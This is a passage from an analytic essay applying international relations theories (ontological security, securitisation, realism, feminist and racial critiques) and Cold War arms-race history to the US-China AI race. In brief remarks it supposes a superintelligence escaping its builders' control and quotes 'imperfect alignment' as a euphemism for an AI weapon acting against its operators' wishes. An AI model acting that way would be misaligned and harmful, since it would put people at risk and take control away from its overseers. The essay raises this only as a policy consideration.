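A state may even cling to a role that puts it in danger. Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, assumes that people need ontological security, a sure sense of who they are, as well as physical safety. Somebody with no idea what to expect from others couldn't plan anything, so people build routines that let them take most things for granted. They become attached to these routines, including harmful ones. One of her examples is an aspiring actor who waits tables. After ten years of poor auditions, he may hold on to being a waiter because his daily routine supports that identity.

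In Mitzen's account, two states that want only to be safe both arm because neither can be sure of the other. After many rounds they still don't know each other's intentions, but each knows very well how the other will behave, and this certainty lets them plan. Eventually each begins to think of itself as a competitor. A peace offer is then unsettling, because accepting it would mean giving up the relationship in which the state knows how to act. The two states may therefore have stopped wanting to escape the rivalry, unlike those in Jervis's spiral model.

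An obvious objection to Mitzen's theory is that states aren't people. Mitzen answers that realists already treat states as people when they say that states want to survive. She adds that citizens' sense of identity depends partly on what distinguishes their country from others. Her theory would also explain why American leaders as different as John Foster Dulles, Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan all reacted to Soviet moves with similar distrust, though Soviet missiles could also explain it.

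Mitzen treats the need for ontological security as constant, so that need alone can't explain why some rivalries end. She thinks this depends on whether a state holds rigidly to its routines or can step back and question them. She uses the Cold War and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict to illustrate the theory, not to test it, and accepts that leaders may also prolong a conflict for practical gain. Fourteen years later, Kinnvall and Mitzen wrote in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics* (2020) that research on the idea had grown quickly but "seems to have reached an impasse".

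If the theory is right, states rigidly attached to a conflict should not debate what the other side wants or look for a way out. The United States doesn't fit this description very well on AI. American researchers and officials have argued openly about whether Beijing wants AGI, and Trump let Nvidia sell China better chips. If Americans are attached to an AI race, the attachment is not yet rigid, perhaps because the rivalry over AI is less than ten years old.

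### Declaring an emergency

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone, usually a person with authority, says that a threat endangers the existence of something people value and that ordinary politics can't deal with it. This is only an attempt to securitise the issue unless the audience agrees, in which case the government may break rules that would normally bind it.

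The theory concerns how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not they are right. It also suggests why the belief can last. Once most people accept that the country's survival is at stake, anyone who questions the threat seems to be putting the country at risk, and some of the evidence may be secret. The government also sets up offices and passes laws that remain after the original argument has weakened.

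Whether the race claim persuades people depends on the policy it is used to support. Congress and two administrations largely accepted it as a good enough reason to stop American companies from selling some of their best products to China. But almost the whole Senate rejected the same argument for a ban on state AI laws. Many of those senators evidently saw China as a threat but didn't think it justified the ban.

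He and Heeks apply the theory to talk of an "AI cold war", a phrase they trace to an October 2018 article in Wired. They reviewed 62 academic publications that used it, along with policy documents they selected by hand. An "AI race" can be a business contest, but calling it an "arms race" or a "cold war" presents the other country as a danger that calls for exceptional measures. "Cold war" also evokes military imagery and memories of the Soviet Union.

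Constructivists don't treat the rivalry as entirely invented. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain than missiles, and governments are investing in military AI. Securitisation can therefore happen without threat inflation. Some of the evidence that critics use to show exaggeration has also become less convincing. One index ranked China 23rd in the world for its government's readiness to use AI, and one count found 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones. Neither figure would have led readers to expect DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

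The Chinese government denounces America's "cold war mentality", but it has also securitised AI. Zeng, one of the scholars He and Heeks review, argues that Beijing does this to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Each government's warnings then become a reason for the other to issue its own. This is plausible, but He and Heeks searched for publications containing a particular phrase, so they found people who either use it or object to it. Their review can't establish how many officials think this way, or whether the phrase changed any policy.

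### When a theory is the prophecy

Scholars can contribute to such beliefs too. *The Role Of Self-Fulfilling And Self-Negating Prophecies In International Relations* (Houghton, 2009) starts from the constructivist point that ideas about the social world help to create it. One of its subjects is democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies don't fight each other. If the leaders of two democracies believe the theory, they have less reason to fear each other's armies, and their belief may make the theory truer. The paper also covers self-negating prophecies, which Merton called suicidal prophecies.

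A more recent example is the "Thucydides trap", Harvard political scientist Graham Allison's phrase for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. In 2015 he judged war between the United States and China "much more likely than recognized at the moment". Other scholars have found faults in his choice of historical cases, but He and Heeks note that prominent politicians in Washington have endorsed the idea.

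Allison meant the Thucydides Trap as a warning, and a leader who takes it that way will look for compromises, which could help prevent a war. But a leader who takes it as a forecast will prepare for war, and China will see the preparations, so the theory could help cause the war it describes.

Houghton also asks how ideas spread among academics and policymakers, and why some prevail over others. Allison's case suggests that influential contacts help. He later wrote a report with Eric Schmidt on China's advantages in AI, including its larger population and the data it could provide.

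### The race with a new finish line

Constructivists should be able to explain why the American race narrative changed in 2025. Biden's senior staff reportedly wanted to reach AGI before China. Trump's advisers also spoke of a race, but they wanted the world to use American technology.

Policy changed along with the rhetoric. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries. Trump's administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect. In July Trump ordered the government to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from the chips to the applications. That December he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

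The obvious constructivist reading is that the relationship with China matters more than what the two countries are competing for. Mitzen writes that competitive states are "simply motivated to compete, whatever the object", which fits this case well. In terms of Wendt's cultures of anarchy, changing the goal from AGI to market share also made China less of an enemy and more of a rival. Selling powerful chips to a commercial rival may be good business, though it would be absurd to sell them to a country that might use them to dominate the seller.

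Constructivism can explain both why the race story lasted and why the policy changed, but it could have explained the opposite policy just as easily. An observer in 2024 could not have used the theory to predict that exports would become the new measure of winning the race.

An account based only on interests can better explain why Washington went from withholding chips to selling them, since the change suited Nvidia and other American firms that wanted customers abroad. But if one group had been using China as a pretext, we would expect it to keep its demands and change its reasons when necessary. Washington instead changed its policy and kept China as the reason.

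Several groups could produce that pattern by taking turns, with whichever one has influence with the president attaching its own demand to an argument that officials already accept. The groups' interests would then explain how the goal of the race changed, but not why officials accept an argument about China more readily than one about jobs or profits. Constructivists would look for the reason in the longer history of US-China relations, and some critics would also point to gendered and racial language.

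The change from Biden to Trump is an imperfect test of whether rivalry beliefs persist, because the incoming and outgoing officials had both distrusted China for years and nobody had to change their mind. Trump did not inherit the rivalry from Biden, since his own first administration had made it official. People who keep the belief when it goes against their own interests would be better evidence. Senator Jim Banks comes close, because he sponsored a bill requiring chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Nvidia, one of the most powerful American companies, opposed it.

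### Fear without a story

Realists have a simpler explanation, that the race persisted because China remained powerful and nobody could be sure what it would do. John Mearsheimer gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumes that no authority stands above states to protect them, that great powers can all hurt one another, and that none can be certain of the others' intentions. He also assumes that they want to survive and think sensibly about how to do so. He concludes, without appealing to lobbyists, identities or shared stories, that great powers will fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain as much power as they can.

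Dale Copeland, reviewing Wendt's 1999 book in 2000, applied a similar argument to the exchange of gestures. A state planning an attack has good reason to appear peaceful, so a friendly gesture may be a trick. Even a sincere one reveals little about the future, because a government can fall or change its mind. Constructivists study how past dealings shape what states believe now. Copeland thought this left them badly equipped to explain how a prudent leader deals with a rival that may be stronger and want something different in ten years.

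This is a serious objection, and AI makes it stronger. Even if Beijing wants only factories full of robots in 2026, it could decide in 2028 to build superintelligence, and it would already have many of the engineers and data centres it needed. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, the others could not correct their mistake.

In the stag hunt, caution was the better choice if the chance that the rival was racing was below one third. If coming second is worth −97 instead of 0, that threshold falls to 1%. No evidence could make a careful official more than 99% sure that Beijing isn't racing, so the official would race even without believing any exaggerated story about China.

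Wendt replies that states are always uncertain about the future but don't always fear each other. American officials don't know who will govern Britain or France in 20 years, and both countries have nuclear weapons, yet the United States isn't preparing for war with either. This only partly answers the realists, who can say that Britain and France are too weak to threaten the United States and that American alarm about China grew as China became more powerful.

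A better reply starts from the −97. Governments have tested hydrogen bombs, so their effects are known, but nobody has seen a superintelligence or knows whether building one first would bring lasting dominance. Officials took the idea of lasting dominance largely from researchers and philanthropists, and it may be correct. But a government that races because of it is acting on a shared story about the prize, even if it would race without any story about China.

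Worst-case thinking also doesn't determine which worst case an official should fear. China might build superintelligence first, or whoever builds it might lose control, in which case hurrying is the dangerous choice. Uncertainty about Chinese intentions can't establish which deserves more weight. Officials who plan much more carefully for a hostile foreign power than for a disobedient machine may do so because hostile powers are familiar, which is the kind of explanation constructivists offer.

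### Where the predictions differ

| If this happened | Realists would expect | Constructivists would expect | Interests alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, friendly country matched the best American models | Growing alarm | Little alarm | Alarm where American firms lost business |
| China fell far behind | Talk of a race fades | It continues for years, perhaps with a new goal | It continues while it brings in money or votes |
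| Relations improved but China stayed as strong | Fear remains | Fear declines | It depends on who gains from better relations |
| Two administrations faced much the same China | Similar policies | Policies that vary with officials' ideas | Policies that vary with who has influence |

Only the last of these has happened in AI. China was about as strong in December 2025 as it had been in January, and its intentions were no easier to read, yet American policy on chips went from tight limits to selling the H200. Mearsheimer's theory does not predict that a great power will sell its main rival better chips. He could call the sale a mistake, as he has called America's earlier policy of helping China grow richer. But if the theory has to treat decades of American policy as a mistake, it is a better guide to what states should do than to what they will do. Realism may better explain Washington's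 move in November 2026 to close China's access to advanced chips through data centres abroad.

Neither of the first two events has occurred. No friendly country has matched the best American models, and China has been catching up. The usual historical example of the third is Mikhail Gorbachev's overtures to the West in the 1980s, which American officials at first dismissed as tricks.

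## Feminist and racial analyses of race language

A belief in rivalry can also last because the people who doubt it find it hard to say so. Feminist scholars have argued since the 1980s that the way defence experts talk about war makes restraint sound weak, and that few experts argue for restraint as a result. Other critics think that old prejudices make Americans more ready to believe in a Chinese threat than the evidence warrants.

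### A year among nuclear strategists

Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, who attended a summer workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy in 1984. Their lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who move between universities, think tanks and government and work out how to deter a nuclear war or fight one. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes the workshop and the year she then spent at the university's centre for defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at different stages of their training.

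The experts called a bomb "clean" if it released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, and they called dead civilians "collateral damage". One lecturer announced that "to disarm is to get rid of all your stuff", and a professor spoke of India's first nuclear test as "losing her virginity". Cohn liked many of these men, and she warns against guessing their motives from their metaphors, which came from the wider culture.

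Cohn came to think that the concepts mattered more than the words. A 1985 article in The New Republic described a world in which every missile carried one warhead and it took two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If each side has 1,000 missiles, an attacker that fires them all destroys 500 and has none left, so the article concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". By then, 1,000 nuclear warheads have exploded in the victim's country. Cohn understood the conclusion only when she realised that the author was counting surviving weapons and leaving out people.

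Nobody at the centre talked about peace. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which meant a balance between weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. When Cohn asked questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant, even if the questions were well informed. They talked to her at length once she used their jargon, but she could no longer express her objections in it, and she could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would kill.

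Cohn argues that learning the experts' language is "a transformative, rather than an additive, process", because by the end learners have stopped seeing the assumptions they meant to question. Many people, including critics of nuclear weapons, had assumed that they could learn the language first and judge it afterwards. Cohn herself once worked hard to discover that two competing arms-control proposals both took permanent conflict with the Soviet Union for granted, then realised that she had known to question this before she arrived and had forgotten.

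She noticed that the analysts, who couldn't know what the Soviet Union intended, planned for whatever it was able to do and soon assumed that it intended to do it. The same assumption is common in arguments about AI, for example when people cite a strong Chinese model as proof that Beijing is racing.

Cohn suspects that this language served mostly as "an ideological curtain" in front of decisions about American nuclear policy made for other reasons. On that view, expert talk about a rivalry is more a cover for policy than a cause of it, but it can still help keep the policy in place by discouraging objections.

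### Thirty million deaths

*Wars, Wimps, and Women* (Cohn, 1993) gives the clearest example of how this works. A physicist told Cohn about modelling a nuclear attack with his colleagues. When they changed some assumptions, the number of immediate deaths fell from 36 million to 30 million, and everyone nodded with approval. He suddenly realised what they were saying and exclaimed that they were talking about "only" 30 million people. Nobody answered or looked at him. He told Cohn that he had felt like a woman, and that he took care never to speak up like that again.

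Cohn explains the man's embarrassment by paired ideas, such as reason and emotion or toughness and weakness, in which people associate the first of each pair with men. A man or woman who expresses distress about casualties seems to have moved to the feminine side and loses authority. Professionals learn to keep such thoughts to themselves, and the group plans without them. Cohn adds that masculinity does not fully explain how these men thought about war, and that much of what they did had little or nothing to do with gender.

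### Morgenthau rewritten

J. Ann Tickner made a similar argument about the theory behind such planning. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, had summarised his view of international politics in six principles, and Tickner (1988) rewrote each of them in *Hans Morgenthau's Principles of Political Realism*.

| Morgenthau's principle | Tickner's version |
|---|---|
| Politics follows objective laws rooted in human nature | These laws rest on a partial, masculine view of human nature, which also includes care and cooperation |
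| States define their interests as power | National interest has many sides, and problems such as nuclear war require cooperation |
| This definition of interest is valid everywhere | Power as domination leaves out what people can achieve by empowering each other |
| Abstract moral principles can't simply govern states | Nobody can separate political action from morality |
| No nation's moral aims are universal laws | Agreed, but nations share some moral hopes that could help to reduce conflict |
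| Politics is a separate sphere with its own standards | Drawing the boundary this way excludes much of what women do and care about |

Tickner calls realism incomplete rather than inaccurate. She accepts that states compete and that some attack each other, but she thinks Morgenthau built his model from one ideal of manhood, the independent man who relies on nobody and protects himself by controlling others. She acknowledges that his six principles don't do justice to his work, and notes that late in life he suggested that power politics had become a fatally defective guide.

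The White House's aim of "global dominance" in AI is a clear example of power as control over others. Tickner's alternative, which the abstract of her chapter calls "mutual enablement", resembles joint caution in the stag hunt, which game theorists can explain without mentioning gender. If gender adds something, it should help explain why officials overlook or don't trust a better outcome that is available to them. Rosemary Bechler, writing for openDemocracy, reports feminist scholars' worry that a masculine idea of independence helps to sustain international anarchy "as a self-fulfilling prophecy". This is close to Wendt's argument about realism, but it also suggests where the first distrustful guesses come from.

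In 1989 Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of cooperation between states, welcomed part of this work and proposed an alliance between his own approach and standpoint feminism, which holds that people with little power can see things the powerful miss. Eschle and Maiguashca (2009) object that he could propose this only by dismissing other feminist work, and Sjoberg and Thies cite the proposal as an example of co-opting feminism.

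Nicholls (2016), in *Feminism and IR and the Conditions for Critical Dialogue*, examines a later exchange. In 1997 Tickner wrote that feminists and other scholars of international relations kept misunderstanding each other because they asked different kinds of questions. Keohane replied in 1998 that she had drawn the contrast too sharply and that most differences were matters of degree. He wanted feminists to make claims that other scholars could check. For instance, they could test whether countries with very unequal relations between men and women behave differently abroad.

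Mary Caprioli did much the same in *Gender Equality and State Aggression* (2003), and found that countries with more equality were less likely to be the first to use force in a dispute. This is useful evidence for Tickner's side, though equal countries differ from unequal ones in many other ways, and it is little help in understanding how officials talk. Tickner replied to Keohane that feminists often want to know how people come to regard something as natural, and that interviews and observation suit this question better than statistics. *Reevaluating Gender and IR Scholarship* (Sjoberg, Kadera and Thies, 2018) recommends using both. That seems right for AI, because Cohn's method can suggest how a belief survives but can't measure how often it survives that way.

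### How silence could pass for agreement

Cohn and Tickner suggest how a race narrative can discourage objections. When people describe AI policy as a contest of strength, a call to slow down sounds weak, so fewer people make one. Others hear no objections and conclude that everyone agrees.

A version of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model shows how much difference a little embarrassment could make. Suppose ten officials are discussing whether to slow down an AI programme, and six privately think they should. The boldest of the six will say so even if nobody else has. The next will speak once one person has, the next once two have, and so on, so all six end up speaking. Now suppose that ridicule makes each of them want one more ally before speaking. Then even the boldest waits for somebody else to go first, so nobody speaks and the chairman concludes that the meeting was unanimous.

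Nobody in this example changed their mind, and the silence could end as suddenly as it began. If one respected outsider called for slowing down, the boldest official would speak, then the next, and soon all six would have spoken.

There is a hint of such a false consensus among the nuclear strategists. Cohn cites interviews by Steven Kull in which some of them seemed aware that their models of nuclear war didn't match the real world. They said they kept using the models because other people believed in them. When Kull asked who these people were, they couldn't name any.

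If the same thing were happening with AI, we would expect officials to express more doubt about the race in private than in public. The little evidence available suggests otherwise, since Biden's senior staff were reportedly blunt in private about beating China. But doubters may also have kept quiet in front of reporters, or never been hired for such jobs.

### What people say about slowing down

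Some well-known statements about AI fit Cohn's account well. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The phrase makes caution sound nervous and useless without giving a reason to think the danger is small. Hegseth's judgement that going too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" also fits. "Imperfect alignment" is a technical euphemism for an AI weapon doing something its operators never wanted, much as "collateral damage" is a euphemism for deaths.

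The same month, Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (quoted in Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Describing the race as a war makes a request for delay sound disloyal. But he was speaking to investors in a company that sells software to armies, so he also had a commercial reason to say this.

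Critics of restraint have started openly accusing its advocates of disloyalty. In May 2026, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, allies of the technology industry attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on the existential threat from AI with two Chinese scholars. Some people also suggested that Chinese propaganda was partly behind local opposition to data centres. Experts told Semafor that it was far-fetched to think China was driving the opposition, although Chinese state media probably did try to exploit the issue. Such accusations could keep someone quiet, but they appeal to patriotism and don't depend on ideas about manhood.

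Many other statements don't fit this pattern. Google's submission to the White House used dry, ordinary industry language, and Newsom didn't mock safety when he vetoed SB 1047. Steve Bannon, whose politics are combative, wanted mandatory testing of AI models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower development, so if race language was silencing people by 2026, it wasn't silencing those with the most influence over frontier AI.

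Race language may affect how people argue for restraint more than whether they do. Two arguments against racing, for example, use strategic terms that a general could repeat without embarrassment. Wang, Schmidt and Hendrycks opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI by warning that China would retaliate, and Katzke and Futerman started from the racers' own assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

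Cohn thought that critics who refuse the experts' language will probably have no influence, while those who adopt it start by accepting assumptions they could have challenged. Katzke and Futerman's readers may agree that America shouldn't race, but also become more convinced that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to subdue everyone else. If they later decide that the danger of losing control is small, they will have a stronger reason to race. Still, an argument that officials will listen to is valuable, and the assumption that superintelligence would give its builder such power may be true.

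### The older story about China

Critics who write about race start from the fact that Americans feared China long before it had an AI industry. An opinion piece on the environmental website Resilience (2025) traces this fear to the nineteenth century. During the Gold Rush, Chinese miners had to pay a special tax, and courts would not hear testimony from Chinese witnesses. In 1882 Congress passed the Chinese Exclusion Act, which barred Chinese labourers from entering the country. The piece exaggerates when it blames this history for an American refusal to cooperate with China on anything.

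An essay from the AI Now Institute accepts that people should worry about the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance and repression, but argues that the report of Schmidt's commission presented a conflict between two civilisations as "both inevitable and just". Governments can bargain over a disagreement, but if their civilisations are incompatible, a bargain only postpones the fight. The essay also argues that such talk gets its emotional force from the "Yellow Peril", the old idea that Asian people and countries are inherently a threat to the West.

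Few American officials have said this outright, but Kiron Skinner did in 2019, when she was the State Department's head of policy planning. She called the rivalry with China a fight with "a really different civilization" and said, overlooking Japan, that America had never before faced a great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian". Her remarks drew a lot of criticism.

The phrase "clean networks" is less direct evidence and harder to interpret. Another AI Now Institute publication objects to plans for such networks, which would be free of Chinese technology, because the phrase implies that anything Chinese is dirty. The objection is understandable, since racists have often described Chinese people as dirty. But engineers also call a computer clean when it has no malicious software, and an official could easily have picked up the word from them.

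Comparing rivals is a better test. The strategists Cohn studied spoke of the Soviet Union in much the same terms now used for China, so a rivalry can produce such language without racial prejudice. American export controls also depend on help from Japan and Taiwan, whose chip industries Washington treats as vital. An administration that saw all Asian countries as a threat would not rely on them.

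Japan in the 1980s is a better case for the racial explanation. It was a democracy and an ally, yet many Americans were alarmed when Japanese companies bought American ones, even though British investors owned more of American industry. Prejudice probably contributed to this alarm. But Japanese firms were also overtaking American ones in cars and memory chips, which British firms were not, and foreign companies found it hard to sell in Japan.

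Suspicion of Chinese people, whatever its cause, could also help make the race real. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against some academics. The department ended it in 2022, after critics complained that it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 such scientists at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and many who considered leaving may stay. But every AI researcher who does move to China strengthens its laboratories, and Americans who see stronger Chinese laboratories will feel surer that they are in a race.

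### What experiments have found

One objection to Cohn's evidence is that she chose the most striking things she heard at one centre, which she doesn't name, and never counted how often people said them. Most professions have tasteless jokes, and she might have heard just as many in a year among surgeons. She can reply that she was describing how the language works. Her account of what happened when she stopped using jargon doesn't depend on the jokes, but it is still one person's experience.

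In *Overdoing Gender* (2013), Willer and colleagues gave students a questionnaire about gender identity and then told them, at random, that their answers were typical of men or of women. Men told they had answered like women expressed more support for the Iraq War than the other men did. The feedback had no effect on women. This is what one would expect if some men support force partly to prove themselves, but the study used a small group of students, and psychologists have failed to replicate many similar small studies.

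Johns and Davies came closer to testing the argument about civilisations in *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations?* (2012). They told people in Britain and the United States about an invented threat, and varied whether the country behind it was a democracy and whether it was mainly Christian or Muslim. People were readier to attack a dictatorship than a democracy, and a Muslim country than a Christian one, even though the threat was the same. However, the experiment was about religion and military strikes, and no published study appears to have tested whether racial or gendered wording changes what people think about slowing down AI.

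Another objection is that women leaders have been as warlike as men. Margaret Thatcher went to war over the Falkland Islands, and Dube and Harish found in *Queens* (2020) that European queens between 1480 and 1913 took part in wars more often than kings did. In AI policy, Gina Raimondo ran the department that imposed the October 2022 chip controls and defended them as firmly as any male colleague.

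This would be a serious problem for a theory that men are naturally aggressive, but Cohn's theory is about what people lose by seeming weak, and a woman may have more to lose. Schwartz and Blair (2020) tested this in *Do Women Make More Credible Threats?* by asking Americans to judge presidents who threatened another country and then backed down. Respondents punished female presidents more for backing down than they punished male presidents who backed down to another man. They also punished male presidents more when the foreign leader was a woman.

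If AI works the same way, a president who had promised to win the race would lose support by slowing down, and a woman might lose more. The loss would be smaller if voters didn't see slowing down as a retreat. Polls suggest that most voters would accept stricter rules, so a politician who expects them to punish caution may be misjudging them.

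## What earlier arms races show about mistaken beliefs

Governments have misjudged rivals' weapons programmes before, and historians can now compare some of those beliefs with what the rivals were doing. In July 2022, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared talk of an AI race with two "mistaken sprints", the American projects to build the atomic bomb before Germany and to catch up with Soviet missiles. People who think the AI race must be won can instead point out that the Soviet Union secretly built more biological weapons after the United States gave them up in 1969.

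### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following April, their colleague Paul Harteck told the German War Office that it could lead to an explosive that would give the first country to use it "an unsurpassable advantage", according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. Physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States feared that Germany would gain that advantage, with good reason. Germany had a uranium programme and some of the world's best physicists, and in 1940 its reactor experiments were about as advanced as the American ones.

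The two programmes then diverged, though nobody in Washington knew it. In January 1941 a German physicist wrongly ruled out graphite for reactors, which left his colleagues dependent on scarce heavy water. By the middle of that year they doubted that any nuclear weapon was feasible. In June 1942 they and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, and Hitler decided against a crash programme. That same month Arthur Compton, who led much of the American research, warned that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that the Germans knew what he knew.

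According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they did not press the point and the Americans did not accept it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wrote in January 1944 that he could not dismiss the danger while any doubt remained. In November 1944 Alsos, an intelligence team that followed the Allied armies, found documents in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had not got beyond research. The last fears ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium.

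The Americans tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The project had acquired other purposes by then. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that its overseers discussed the Japanese fleet as a target in May 1943, although the chemist Glenn Seaborg and others on the project believed until 1945 that the bomb was meant for Germany. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory of a conversation, but Rotblat did resign when he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb project, while his colleagues stayed.

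Fear of a German bomb never made Germany race, because the Germans did not know how large the American project was and doubted that anyone could finish a bomb during the war. But the fear did help start a race with the Soviet Union, whose spies stole the American design and whose scientists tested a copy in 1949. The Bulletin article argues that the Soviets could not have built a bomb so quickly without the American sprint, but accepts that the scientists were right to call for the sprint in 1942, given what they knew. The mistake was easier to avoid in 1944, when officials had evidence that the original reason for the sprint no longer applied.

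### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet missile programme might be on a "crash" basis. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. He was bluffing, but CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June, according to Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the agency. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies approved a forecast of how many ICBM launchers the Soviets would have:

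| Date | Actual number | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

American analysts saw the Soviets repeatedly test their first ICBM and assumed they would deploy it widely. But the missile was enormous and could not stay fueled for long, so Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and waited for a better one. The analysts had inferred Soviet plans from Soviet abilities, a habit Cohn later noticed among nuclear strategists.

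There was evidence against the forecast at the time. The Soviets carried out 15 missile tests over nine months, when American experts had expected 20 to 30. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large force would require up to 500,000 construction workers, yet nobody could find an operational site away from the test range. The Air Force answered that the intelligence agencies must have missed the sites.

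The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, so it had an interest in a large Soviet threat. Democratic senators, including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, used the supposed missile gap against President Eisenhower. Khrushchev also gained the prestige of a missile force without paying for one. All this fits Snyder's theory of threat inflation, but some interested parties were nearly right. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, made low forecasts that were the closest to the truth. Experts from missile contractors also sat on the panel that persuaded the agencies that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort.

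The search for the supposed Soviet missiles also did damage. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. In August a satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union taken from space. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax.

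*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still thought there were about 50. The Bulletin article, following the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, wrongly gives the estimate as "exactly four", a number analysts reached only later. Better evidence also improved the agencies' forecasts. They now expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and there were 91.

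The correction did not stop the American build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap. Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles the next month, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted the missiles whatever the Soviets had, and no president could easily have cancelled weapons he had campaigned for.

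Soviet leaders could see this happening. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that America was well ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. He had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles that could hit Europe but not the United States, and in 1962 he sent such missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the ICBMs he lacked. His successors built ICBMs so quickly that by about 1970 they had more than the Americans. Even then, the Soviet General Staff thought its missiles were inferior and hurried to develop new ones, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

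The American build-up only partly explains the Soviet one. According to the 1961 estimate, written before most of the Minutemen existed, Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBMs, and their goals would depend increasingly on developments such as the number of protected American missile sites. The American missiles most likely made the Soviet force larger and led the Soviets to build it sooner. An American who had warned of a missile gap in 1957 could then feel vindicated by the Soviet arsenal of 1970, as in Merton's "reign of error".

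### Biological weapons after 1969

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, with inspections and a ban on research. The American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, and their governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

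A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes a network of 40 to 50 facilities, including factories that could together start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. Several facilities belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name only. The director of a major laboratory revealed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it, yet repeatedly denied to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher that it existed.

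Many Soviet officials seem to have doubted that the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons. The former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had all heard at KGB briefings that the work was continuing. One story was that it had moved to companies and universities. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. American publications also aroused suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article on "ethnic weapons", diseases that would harm some races more than others. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers probably read it that way.

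American intelligence gave the Soviets another reason for doubt. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed them false information about American chemical and biological research, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent reported that a secret weapons programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971 and ended it by the middle of the year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that it may have led to a huge increase in Soviet anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true, since the false reports might have changed how much anthrax the Soviets made without affecting that decision. The documents from the time of the decision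 are still secret, so neither claim is certain.

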